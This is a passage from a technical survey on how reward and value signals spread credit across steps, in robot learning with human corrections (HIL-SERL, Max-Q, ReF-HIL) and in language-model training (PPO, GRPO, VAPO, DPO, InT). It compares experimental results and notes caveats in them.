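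Suppose there are ten steps a second, rewards vary randomly by about 1 per step, and the data include 100 drives passing on each side. The Monte Carlo estimate of the difference in value between passing on the left and on the right then has a typical error of about 11, compared with about 0.8 for TD. If passing on the left is better by 3, TD will usually detect it, while Monte Carlo will often miss it.

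Cheikhi and Russo call the relevant quantity the trajectory crossing time. It is the expected number of steps until two trajectories, one from each starting state, have visited a common state, possibly at different times. The trajectories are paired so that this happens as early as possible. TD's mean squared error for the difference in value between the two starting states is at most proportional to this time, whereas Monte Carlo's error generally grows with the length of the whole task.

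They also simulated a process with five possible states at each step. With 120 steps and 2,000 trajectories, TD's mean squared error was about five times smaller for the value of a state and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two states. In another simulation, trajectories from different starting states shared no states until a chosen step. TD's advantage shrank as that step moved later, and disappeared when the trajectories shared states only at the end.

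This theory covers a table of states, a fixed policy and a large amount of data. It doesn't cover a critic that has to detect from camera images that two trajectories pass through the same state, or the resources needed to train one.

### Does copying get worse on long tasks?

Behaviour cloning needs no critic, but the usual objection is that its errors compound. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, and a mistake ruins every later step. A mistake at step t loses about T − t steps, so the expected loss is roughly εT²/2. If ε is 0.0001, making the task ten times longer, from 100 steps to 1,000, makes the expected loss almost 100 times larger, from about 0.5 steps to about 48.

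If the agent instead recovers from each mistake within five steps, the expected losses are 0.05 and 0.5 steps, and they grow only in proportion to T. This is why it helps to collect corrections in the states the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues proved a limit of roughly uεT for DAgger, where u is the largest loss that one mistake can cause if the expert acts from then on. The limit is linear in T when mistakes are easy to correct. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the limit is quadratic again.

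Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that this comparison overstates cloning's disadvantage because it keeps ε fixed as the task gets longer, even though longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps. If the same policy applies at every step, ten times as many labels should reduce ε by about a factor of ten, which cancels one factor of T.

They analysed cloning that minimises −log π(a_h|s), added up over whole demonstrations. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the policy's shortfall is at most a constant times

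R log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the largest possible return. If success earns 1 at the end, R is 1 for any length of task. If every step can earn a reward, R grows in proportion to T, and so does the limit. They also proved that online methods such as DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions.

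The result assumes that the expert's policy is one the learner can choose. This fails if the person reacts to something the agent's sensors don't record. The formula also counts demonstrations, and a 1,000-step demonstration takes a person ten times as long as a 100-step one. So human effort still grows with the length of the task, though more slowly than the older argument implied. A long task alone is not enough reason to add a critic.

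In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared cloning with offline reinforcement learning that has access to rewards. When all the data comes from an expert, reinforcement learning can do better if only a few states are critical, meaning that only a few actions there lead to a good result. In driving, a junction may be critical, but many steering angles are fine on an empty road. Reinforcement learning only has to choose one of those angles, while cloning tries to reproduce the expert's exact choice in both places.

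Noisy data gives reinforcement learning another advantage over cloning because it contains mistakes and their consequences. A critic can learn from these which actions to avoid, while cloning copies the mistakes. Kumar and colleagues showed that offline reinforcement learning with sufficiently noisy data can beat cloning with an equal amount of expert data, especially on long tasks. There is little reason to expect the critic to help if the data comes from an expert and nearly every step requires one exact action.

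### Giving unlabelled steps a reward of zero

Offline reinforcement learning normally needs a reward for every transition, which takes a lot of work if people supply the rewards. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that giving every unlabelled transition a reward of 0 often works well. This reduces the number of labels people must provide and avoids training a reward model.

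In a task where only success earns a reward, unlabelled steps can be given a reward of 0, which is correct for nearly all of them. The unlabelled data still shows which states lead to which, so backups can carry the value of a labelled success through it. An unlabelled success wrongly gets 0, but this error may do no harm. Suppose an agent has left the corridor from A to E 100 times, and a person labelled only ten of these exits as successes. The average reward for leaving is then 0.1 instead of 1. All the values in the corridor are a tenth of what they should be, but walking towards the exit still has the highest value.

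If people label some successes more often than others, the agent can rank them wrongly. When unlabelled successes get a reward of 0, an exit worth 1 that people label 10% of the time averages 0.1. An exit worth 0.5 that they label half the time averages 0.25, so the agent prefers the worse exit. Yu and colleagues describe a trade-off between this bias and the benefit of more data, and they reduced the bias by weighting the transitions.

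The meaning of 0 also depends on the other rewards. A missing label counts as failure if success earns 1, but as approval in RLIF, where the step before a takeover earns −1 and 0 is the best possible reward.

### Hours of practice on a robot arm

HIL-SERL (*Science Robotics*, 2025) is the best-known evidence that backups can save time on real robots. For each task, Luo and colleagues first trained a classifier to recognise success, using about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples that took around five minutes to collect. They then gave the agent 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person corrected it as it practised. The classifier supplied a reward only at the end of the task. Half the transitions in each training batch came from the demonstrations and corrections, and half came from online experience.

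The agent succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of the 12 tasks it trained on. Training took between one and two and a half hours for most tasks, including resets and computation. For ten of the tasks, Luo and colleagues also trained an HG-DAgger policy with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL training time |
|---|---|---|---|
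| Clipping a USB cable | 95% | 100% | 1.25 hours |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 79% | 100% | 1 hour |
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 1.5 hours |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 6 hours |

The two methods used similar amounts of human input, so HIL-SERL gained more from each correction. The gain was small on cable clipping, which imitation could already do, and largest on the timing belt. HIL-SERL's robots also averaged 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 seconds for the imitation policies. Discounting future rewards favours policies that finish sooner, whereas imitation copies the person's pace along with their actions.

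Besides using backups, HIL-SERL differed from the other method in having a success reward and learning from the robot's own attempts, including the failures. Human corrections also mattered. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the same algorithm reached a success rate of 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the car dashboard task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed on all three tasks in that comparison. A few well-timed corrections therefore saved more human effort than a large set of demonstrations.

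Luo and colleagues also looked for critical states in the memory-card task by adding small random changes to the robot's actions and measuring how much the Q-values changed. As training went on, the robot's paths narrowed into a funnel leading to the slot, and the states it visited most had high Q-values that fell sharply when the action changed. This fits Kumar and colleagues' explanation, although the test measured the critic's predictions rather than the actual results of the changed actions.

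### Learned values without bootstrapping

A value function trained without TD learning can also help a robot. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, improved a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. Physical Intelligence, the company behind it, describes a robot that can't insert the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. The value function is meant to identify the grasp as the mistake, not the failed insertion.

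People label each attempt as a success or a failure. In a successful attempt, the value of each state is minus the number of steps left, and states in failed attempts get a large negative value. A network learns to predict these values, which are Monte Carlo returns from the recorded attempts. Learning from one attempt can affect the network's predictions for another only because the network gives similar values to similar images.

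RECAP then estimates how much each stretch of movement helped. Suppose the predicted time to success falls from 400 steps to 320 over 50 steps of movement. The robot made 80 steps of progress in 50, so the advantage is +30. The system labels movements whose advantage is above a threshold with the text "Advantage: positive" and the rest as negative, then trains the model on all of them. When the robot works on its own, the model receives the positive text and produces the kind of movement that was paired with it in training.

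Amin and colleagues always mark human corrections as positive, which assumes that the person's actions are good. The value function also learns from rescued attempts, so a mistake that a person repaired can receive some credit. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, so a 200-step rescue still lowers the mistake's value by 200, but that penalty is too small if the robot would have failed without help.

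Training on the robots' own experience more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised completions per hour by 50%. Assembling boxes took more human effort, as each of two rounds included 360 attempts with human interventions and 600 by the robot alone. Completions per hour fell after the first round but reached twice the starting level after the second.

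Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an off-policy Q-function would be better in principle, but they found Monte Carlo values simple and highly reliable. Their results support training with a learned value function, but don't show that backups are necessary. The results also show that how the policy uses those values matters, because two other ways of training it on the same data gave much lower throughput.

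*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapted RECAP to humanoid robots in shops. Its value function is needed only during training, so it adds no computing time when the robots are working. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence presented a way to add fast online reinforcement learning to its models for precise tasks. A month later, its *π0.7* (2026) described a single general model that performs as well as specialist versions on many dexterous tasks. If one model can replace many specialists, people may not have to supervise separate practice for each task.

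### Thirty minutes against five hours

Wang and Wang challenge TD most directly with their Max-Q method, whose critic learns from Monte Carlo returns. They argue that a TD critic is slow to learn from a successful human intervention, because its target depends on what the current policy would do next, and that policy is poor early in training. With Monte Carlo returns, the recorded return immediately raises the critic's value for the human's actions.

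The table compares HIL-SERL with the version of Max-Q that plans several actions at a time.

| Task | Max-Q: success | Max-Q: time | HIL-SERL: success | HIL-SERL: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug (real) | 99% | 0.5 hours | 100% | about 5 hours |
| Peg insertion (simulated) | 99% | 0.32 hours | 100% | 3.2 hours |
| Square assembly (simulated) | 99% | 0.38 hours | 100% | 3.85 hours |

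In simulation, the peg task also took about 8,800 environment steps instead of 200,000, and the square task took 14,900 instead of 340,000. Wang and Wang estimated the step counts for runs where they weren't logged. They don't report how much people intervened, so the saving in human effort is unknown.

Several details make the time saving look larger than it may be. In simulation, the reported times leave out training before the first saved checkpoint for every method except HIL-SERL. The times also run to each method's best result, so HIL-SERL's five hours are the time it took to reach 100%, not 99%. In the original HIL-SERL experiments, a similar USB task took two and a half hours. Each of the six methods also has the same success rate on the real USB task as on the simulated peg task, an unlikely coincidence that makes an independent repeat especially valuable.

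A tenfold saving, even if real, wouldn't show that Monte Carlo returns caused it, because Max-Q also changes how the actor learns, by having it imitate the better of two actions. Planning several actions at a time explains some of the speed too, since Max-Q took an hour to reach 96% on the USB task without it. Wang and Wang had planned a test that changes only the critic, from Monte Carlo to TD, but had not yet reported the results.

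The result is still plausible because these tasks are short and each episode ends in a clear success or failure. As in the corridor, a recorded return then gives every step in the episode a value at once.

### Giving the critic a head start

A critic trained with TD backups can avoid much of the wait for value to spread by using a second critic's estimates. ReF-HIL (Luo et al., Tsinghua University, 2026) trains a separate reference critic on successful human experience. This critic uses implicit Q-learning, an offline method that learns values without evaluating actions outside the data. Its estimates act as a floor for the main critic's estimates. For example, if the reference critic gives an action 0.6, training raises the main critic's estimate if it is 0.2 but the floor has no effect if it is already 0.8.

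The agent started each task with 20 demonstrations and reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, not counting pretraining. The final success rates came from 60 trials per task.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Assembling gears | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
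| Routing two cable branches | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

Cable routing benefited most from the reference values and the corrections to actions before a takeover, which together raised success from 46.7% to 95.0%. Luo and colleagues then compared the critics' estimates along one successful run of 57 steps. After about five minutes of training, the critic without this guidance gave sensible values near the end of the run but much too low ones earlier on. Value had not yet spread back to the start of the task, much as in the early passes through the corridor. This critic's average error was 0.648, compared with 0.136 for the full method.

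This experiment shows that human data can supply useful values for early steps before the agent's own successes do. It doesn't compare TD with Monte Carlo, because both versions use TD backups. The run was also a single example from late in training, and the trials tested one trained policy per method, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

Human guidance can also slow learning if the agent must always stay close to it. In another cable-routing test, Luo and colleagues added a permanent penalty for departing from the reference action. After about 70 minutes, this agent succeeded 45% of the time and still needed a person for 11.3% of the steps. The agent without the penalty succeeded 90% of the time with no interventions. The reference policy succeeded only 65% of the time, so staying close to it probably held the agent back. Each version had only one training run.

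### Using values to call for help less often

A value function can also reduce human effort by detecting when the robot needs help. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds automatic intervention to HIL-SERL. The system tracks the estimated value over several steps and intervenes when progress has stalled for a while. It then finds a similar situation from past interventions, picks a high-value state that followed it, and steers the robot towards that state. A person takes over only if this doesn't work.

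On five real tasks, people controlled HIL-SERL's robot for 34.3% of the training steps on average. With the automatic interventions, that fell to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. On two of the tasks, Deng and colleagues tested a version that did not use the trend in the values, and people controlled the robot for 16.9% of the steps instead of 11.1%.

The 14.6% covers only the new training runs. The system also needs a store of earlier interventions and a value function trained on earlier successes and failures. It therefore saves the most when people can reuse that preparation, for example to train several policies for the same task.

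### Why HIL-SERL's scores differ so much

HIL-SERL was perfect in its original tests and failed almost completely in some later ones.

| Experiments | Tasks | HIL-SERL's success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests by Luo and colleagues | 12 | 100% on every task |
| Wang and Wang | 3 | 100% on every task |
| Deng and colleagues | 5 | 60% to 90% |
| Liu and colleagues (PACT) | 5 | 10% to 85% |
| *OHP-RL* | 3 | 16% to 98% |
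| ReF-HIL, by Luo and colleagues | 5 | 0% to 16.7% |

The short training budget probably explains much of HIL-SERL's failure in the Q-OIL experiments, where agents had only 8,000 or 12,000 steps. HIL-SERL's original tasks took at least an hour of training, and Wang and Wang's simulated peg task took it about 200,000 environment steps. A short budget would also explain why HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five of ReF-HIL's tasks, although it had lost to HIL-SERL in the original tests. Imitation can produce useful behaviour after a few corrections, whereas a new critic first has to spread value back from successful endings.

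The tasks also differ in difficulty. In *OHP-RL*, the same team with the same robot had success rates of 98% for pressing a bell, 36% for pushing a ball and 16% for moving a sandbag. The ball's path was hard to predict, and the bag changed shape when the robot picked it up. Even tasks with the same name may not be equally hard. The success rate for inserting a memory card was 100% in the original tests and 85% in Deng and colleagues' tests, but the second figure comes from only 20 trials and is consistent with a true rate from about 62% to 97%.

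Results also depend on tuning. HIL-SERL's developers chose the cameras for each task, cropped the images, and collected more examples when the success classifier made errors. A rival team that adapts the public code to another robot has less experience with these choices and more reason to spend time on its own method. Operators may also intervene differently. HIL-SERL's developers advise against long takeovers that end in success, but ReF-HIL's procedure allows them and trains on them. If operators also made such takeovers when training the HIL-SERL baseline, they may have inflated its value estimates.

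The original scores are therefore the best guide to what an experienced team can achieve with enough time, while the later scores are more relevant to a team that has only an hour with a new robot. Neither set isolates the effect of TD backups, because no experiment in the table changes only the critic's target.

### When to expect a saving

Spreading value is most likely to save environment steps and human labels when labels are rare, many trajectories pass through the same situations, and the critic can recognise those situations. It also helps if the agent has tried both good and bad actions, and if only a few moments decide the outcome. A robot that fits parts together can meet all these conditions, because it reaches the same slot from many directions, fails in many ways, and needs a person only to say whether the part is in.

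Spreading value helps little if trajectories don't meet until the end, if people already label nearly every step, or if imitation almost always succeeds and the agent doesn't need to be faster than the person. In these cases a critic mostly adds computing time. On short tasks with clear endings, Monte Carlo returns may provide most of the benefit of a value function without bootstrapping.

Spreading value can do harm if the state leaves out something that affects the outcome. It can also take more human effort than it saves if people keep rescuing the agent and the critic assigns high value to the mistakes that led to the rescues. A practical check is to let the agent finish some episodes without help. If its estimated values keep rising but its unaided success rate doesn't, more backups on the same data are unlikely to fix the problem.

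## How does a judgement of a whole response reach the words of a language model?

When a person compares two chatbot answers, one judgement covers hundreds or thousands of words. Training has to turn that judgement into a change in the probability of each word. Robot tasks with human supervisors seldom last more than a few hundred steps, so a long answer is a harder test of how far a label can spread.

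### Writing as a series of actions

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-response token. The discount factor γ is 1.

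With human feedback, the reward comes from a model trained on people's comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' reward model gave every step in a clip its own reward. A chatbot's reward model usually gives one score to the finished response, so every token before the last is unlabelled.

Once two responses differ by one token, they never reach the same state again, because the state contains everything written so far. By Cheikhi and Russo's reasoning, if the values were stored in a table, TD would give the same estimates as Monte Carlo returns. A judgement of one response can affect the values in another only if the network treats the two texts as similar.

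### PPO, step by step

For years the standard training method was PPO (proximal policy optimisation) with a critic. The critic usually starts as a copy of the language model or the reward model, modified to output a number instead of a next token.

In each round, the language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Each token also costs the model a penalty for drifting from the model it started as:

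β(log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s))

Here π is the current model, π_ref is the starting model and β is a small constant. With β at 0.1, a token that has become twice as likely receives a penalty of 0.07. The penalty gives the unlabelled tokens a small reward, but it contains no information about what the person liked.

The critic then estimates the value of the text before each token, and the TD error compares neighbouring estimates:

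δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up the current and later TD errors with shrinking weights, much as TD(λ) does:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far one batch can change any probability. The critic also trains on the new responses. The reward model stays fixed, but *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that the critic has to adapt to a changing policy.

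In an invented example, a three-token response earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.

| Token | Critic's estimate before it | TD error | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The critic's estimate falls when the model writes the second token. With λ at 0, that token becomes less likely even though the response succeeded. With λ at 1, all three tokens become more likely, and the second gains least.

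### How far the outcome travels

The final reward enters only the last TD error. With λ at 0.95, a token 100 steps earlier receives that error multiplied by 0.006, and a token 400 steps earlier by about 1.2 billionths. About 95% of the weight falls on the first 60 TD errors after a token is written. The language model's training signal for the opening of a long response therefore comes almost entirely from how the critic's estimate changes over the next few sentences. This is enough if the critic has learned which openings lead to good responses, but otherwise the model learns from the critic's errors.

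With λ at 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that token. The full outcome therefore counts towards every token's advantage, however early the token. This increases variance, because a good opening loses credit whenever the model makes a mistake 1,000 tokens later. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time from a certain point. Even with a perfect critic, the next token gets an advantage of +0.4 after a success and −0.6 after a failure, whether or not that token affected the result.

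The same choice applies to the critic's training target. When λ is 1, the target is the recorded outcome, but when λ is lower, value spreads back to earlier states over many updates, as in the corridor.

### What the critic has learned

Most research on these critics uses maths problems, where a program, not a person, sets the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one. These experiments can test how credit spreads through a response, but they leave out the errors of human judges and of reward models trained on their judgements.

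Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the estimates of PPO's critic with direct measurements. Text generation can restart from any point, so they had the model continue each partial solution 256 times and counted how often it succeeded. For most of training, the critic picked the best of five possible next steps little more often than chance. Its estimates were also less accurate later in a solution. Yet by a standard measure, the critic explained 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes. It may have learned which problems were easy but not which steps helped to solve them.

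VinePPO replaces the critic with nine fresh continuations from the start of each reasoning step. If three of the nine continuations from the start of a step succeed, and six of the nine from its end do, every token in that step gets an advantage of 0.33. A model with 1.1 billion parameters matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time, although each training round took up to five times as long. A model with 7 billion parameters matched it in two thirds of the time, with rounds up to twice as long. Nine continuations worked better than three or one.

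These were small models from 2024, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens. The PPO baseline set λ to 1, so fading rewards can't explain its weakness. But its advantages included the whole later outcome, while VinePPO's covered only the change over one step, so the two methods differed in more than the accuracy of their values. VinePPO also needs a reward for every continuation. An answer checker can provide these with little compute, but with human feedback a reward model would have to score them all.

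### Giving every token the same credit

If the critic can't tell good steps from bad ones, it is an expensive thing to train. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops it. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and every token in response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The rewards can come from a reward model or an automatic check. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Every token in the correct responses gets +1.73, and every token in the incorrect ones gets −0.58, so a correct line of algebra in a failed solution loses probability along with the mistake that followed it.

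Training on many responses can still separate the credit due to different steps. If all eight responses begin with the same sentence, the two pushes of +1.73 and the six of −0.58 cancel, so that sentence's probability hardly changes. A step that appears only in the correct responses gets only positive pushes. Many comparisons of clips can similarly reveal which steps people like, and both methods rely on the network generalising between similar steps, which here may be worded differently.

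*VeriGate* (2026) notes that when all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. This happens most often on problems the model never solves. Even so, GRPO and related methods largely displaced PPO for training models to reason. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes the change to how difficult and expensive it is to train an accurate critic for a large language model.

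### Repairing the critic

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) argued that PPO's critic had failed for fixable reasons. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths with long written reasoning. Under ordinary PPO, the responses became much shorter and the scores fell.

They traced this partly to starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score finished text and rated a response lower the earlier it broke off. As a critic, it predicted that value would rise as the response went on, which made the TD errors positive whatever the model wrote. Early tokens got the largest undeserved advantages, and the model shifted towards short answers. The other cause was that the final reward faded with λ at 0.95, which kept the critic from learning what early text was worth.

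Yuan and colleagues first train the critic on responses from a fixed policy until its predictions are good. During reinforcement learning, they then set λ to 1 for the critic and to a lower value for the policy. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, PPO solved 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and the repaired PPO 41.9%. With twice that limit, the repaired PPO solved 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. An automatic rule-based check supplied the rewards, and Yuan and colleagues also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, reasoning that a model can't exploit such a check the way it can exploit a learned reward.

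The tests of the policy's λ are the most informative about credit. With λ at 0.95 or 0.99, the model solved about 41% or 42% of the problems, but with λ at 1 it solved 29.4%. At 0.95, almost none of the final reward reaches the start of a long response directly, so the critic must have supplied useful credit there, or the model would have done worse at that setting.

Kazemnejad and colleagues, by contrast, found that λ = 1 worked best. Their responses were much shorter, and they didn't pretrain the critic in this way, so its estimates may have been too poor to rely on.

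*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added further changes, including a λ for the policy that depends on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l)

This gives 0.95 for 400 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. The table shows scores on the 2024 AIME and leaves out changes that have little to do with values. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, has no critic.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
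| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

VAPO's peak score was 60 or 61 in each of three runs. The version without a separate λ for the critic trained the critic on bootstrapped targets, which lowered the score by 27 points. The full method therefore uses the critic's estimates to spread credit to the policy but trains the critic itself on recorded outcomes. The length-dependent λ makes the advantage cover a much longer stretch of the text, but the method still depends on the critic. In an 8,000-token response, the last TD error is multiplied by only about two billionths when it reaches the first token.

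VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for critics than it looks, because VAPO also imitates the correct responses it finds. It scored 54 without that imitation.

### Critics in 2026

Research in 2026 found that ordinary critics often still fail, but that better ones can beat the group average. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) compared an ordinary critic with the group average on models with 4 billion parameters. The critic did better on a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, slightly worse at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and worse at Sudoku.

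They then gave the critic information that the policy didn't have. For the puzzles and Sudoku this was the solution, and for the programs it was the other responses in the group and their rewards. This critic gave the best results in every setting, with the largest gain on Sudoku. A critic without the solved grid has to work out much of the puzzle to judge a single move. The extra information doesn't change the average direction of the policy's training, as long as it doesn't depend on the token being judged. The critic could use a fixed answer, for instance, but not a comment on the finished response.

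In another test, Venkatraman and colleagues mixed the critic's estimate with the group average, giving the critic more weight as its predictions improved. The mixture did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It did better than the group average on two tasks but worse at Sudoku.

All these runs set λ to 1. In another experiment on the puzzles, lowering λ to 0.999888 significantly improved the results with both kinds of critic. At that setting, the first token of an 8,192-token response still receives 40% of the last TD error. Many earlier studies compared 1 only with values such as 0.95, so they would have missed this range. Each setting had two runs, and the methods with a critic used more computing power than the group-average method.

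In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can detect progress within a response. They measured the true chance of success at nine points in each response, using 128 continuations per point. PPO's critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one solution, the model correctly deduced that sin²x = 0 but then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only answer. The chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.04.

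TPPO's critic outputs a number at each token, and the sum of the numbers so far is its estimate of the log-odds of success. The idea comes from Bayes' rule. If a response has a 50% chance of success, and its next token is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the chance rises to 75%. The critic trains only on final outcomes, without bootstrapping. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of maths problems.

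| Method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| VAPO | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

VAPO's lead over methods without a critic disappeared in these tests, which used smaller models and another team's implementation.

TPPO's gains are large, but they may not come mainly from better credit for individual steps. With a fixed policy, its critic got the direction of change right only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. The main experiments used λ = 1, where the advantage depends on the level of the critic's estimate. The sign accuracy of those advantages improved much more during training, by 15 to 20 percentage points. A better estimate of how likely the whole response is to succeed could explain much of that improvement.

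### Preference training as a Q-function

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model or critic. It gives each token the score

β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

and adds up the scores over each response. Training raises the total for the response that people preferred relative to the total for the other. The method was first derived by treating a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived it again for single tokens.

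They start from the formula that links a policy to its Q-values in SQIL and IQ-Learn, with a scale β: log π(a|s) equals (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β. Substituting the Bellman equation, with the penalty for drifting from the starting model included, gives

β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Adding this up over a response cancels the values in between and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so its value also cancels when they are compared. Fitting preferences between whole responses therefore also fits token-level Q-values, which are the numbers the language model already computes to choose its next token. These values satisfy the Bellman equation by construction, and training never performs a backup.

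If only the end of the response earns a reward, r is 0 at every earlier token. In a model that has fitted the right preferences everywhere, each of those tokens then has a score of V(s′) − V(s), the credit that a perfect critic would give it. But a single comparison constrains only the difference between two totals. One DPO update pushes every token in the preferred response up and every token in the other down, with equal strength within each response. Differences in credit between tokens have to emerge over many comparisons, as with GRPO.

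The derivation also can't identify the words a person liked because, as with IQ-Learn, many different rewards fit the same policy.

As evidence on credit, Rafailov and colleagues offer an illustration from a model trained on human comparisons of summaries. One summary described a job offer of 38k for an entry-level position. They changed it to 250k for a management position, and the two false details stood out in the trained model's token scores, while the other words kept similar scores. They call this an early sign. A few examples can't show how often the scores are right, or whether they would reveal a subtle error in a long argument.

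In a larger test, the researchers searched for summaries with a high total probability under the trained model. Keeping the five best partial summaries at each step raised how often GPT-4 preferred the results to the summaries people had favoured by 10% to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse. The token scores helped guide the search, but the search could also select summaries that the scores mistakenly rated highly.

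### Letting the model find its own mistake

Another way to localise credit is to replace the first wrong step in a solution and train on the replacement. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model compare its own failed solution with a reference solution, identify its first error, and write a single step to replace it. They call this an intervention.

They tested it on 334 olympiad-level problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Each result in the table comes from 32 continuations per problem.

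| Where the model continued from | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| After its original error | 29 | 0.07% |
| Just before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| After a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| After a correction written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

Yang and colleagues then trained the model to reproduce the correct part of each failed solution followed by the corrected step. This is similar to DAgger, but the correction replaces the mistake itself, whereas a human takeover often comes late. Unlike GRPO, it also doesn't penalise the correct steps before the mistake. More than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th reasoning step, so GRPO would have made many correct steps less likely.

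After training to copy the correct opening and the corrected step, the model solved 202 of 235 problems at least once. It solved 162 when the opening was left out, and 111 when the rest of the successful solution was added to both. Yang and colleagues think that copying complete solutions leaves the model less room to explore.

The second stage was ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO, using automatic checks of the final answers. Together, the two stages raised accuracy by nearly 14% over the starting model on 40 olympiad-level problems, though some of that gain came from the reinforcement learning. The method also depends heavily on reference solutions, which people wrote for many of the problems. A request for advice or a short story has no such solution to compare with.
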